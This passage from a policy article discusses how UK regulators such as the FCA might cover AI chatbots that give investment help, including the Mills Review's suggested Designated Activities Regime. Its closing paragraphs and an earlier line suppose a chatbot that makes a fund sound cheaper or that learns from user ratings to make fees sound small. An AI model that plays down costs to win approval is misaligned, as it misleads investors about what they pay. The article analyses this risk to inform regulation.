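This argument is much weaker for companies that the existing duties do not cover. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and financial advisers, said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that the regulatory boundary should evolve to maintain a level playing field for regulated firms. Otherwise, a bank that shows the full cost in dollars might lose customers to a chatbot that makes a similar fund sound cheaper. Regulated firms have a commercial interest in constraining their competitors, but customers would also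 benefit from comparable protection. According to EconoTimes, about 80% of the less experienced investors in the FCA's survey of people aged 18 to 40 had used AI for help with investing.

Existing law may also cover more than the FCA thinks. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argued that the regulator's view of general-purpose chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny", while acknowledging real legal complications. If some chatbot answers already count as regulated advice, the FCA could act without new legislation, but it would have to decide how a company could comply when its chatbot also discusses subjects unrelated to finance.

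Mills suggested using the Designated Activities Regime, an option between full regulation and disclaimers. It lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under the FCA's rules without making the company seek full authorisation. The government could, for example, designate paid recommendations of financial products by AI systems. A company that took money to recommend a fund would then have to state its fees in a standard format, keep records and let auditors test whether payment changed the wording. It could still answer general questions about inflation or stock splits without a licence.

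Such a rule would cover the clearest conflict of interest at fairly low cost, but it would miss a chatbot that took no payments and had learned from users' ratings to make fees sound small. To prevent that, regulators would need a wider rule on how developers train models for financial questions, or developers would have to choose to keep those ratings out of the training reward.
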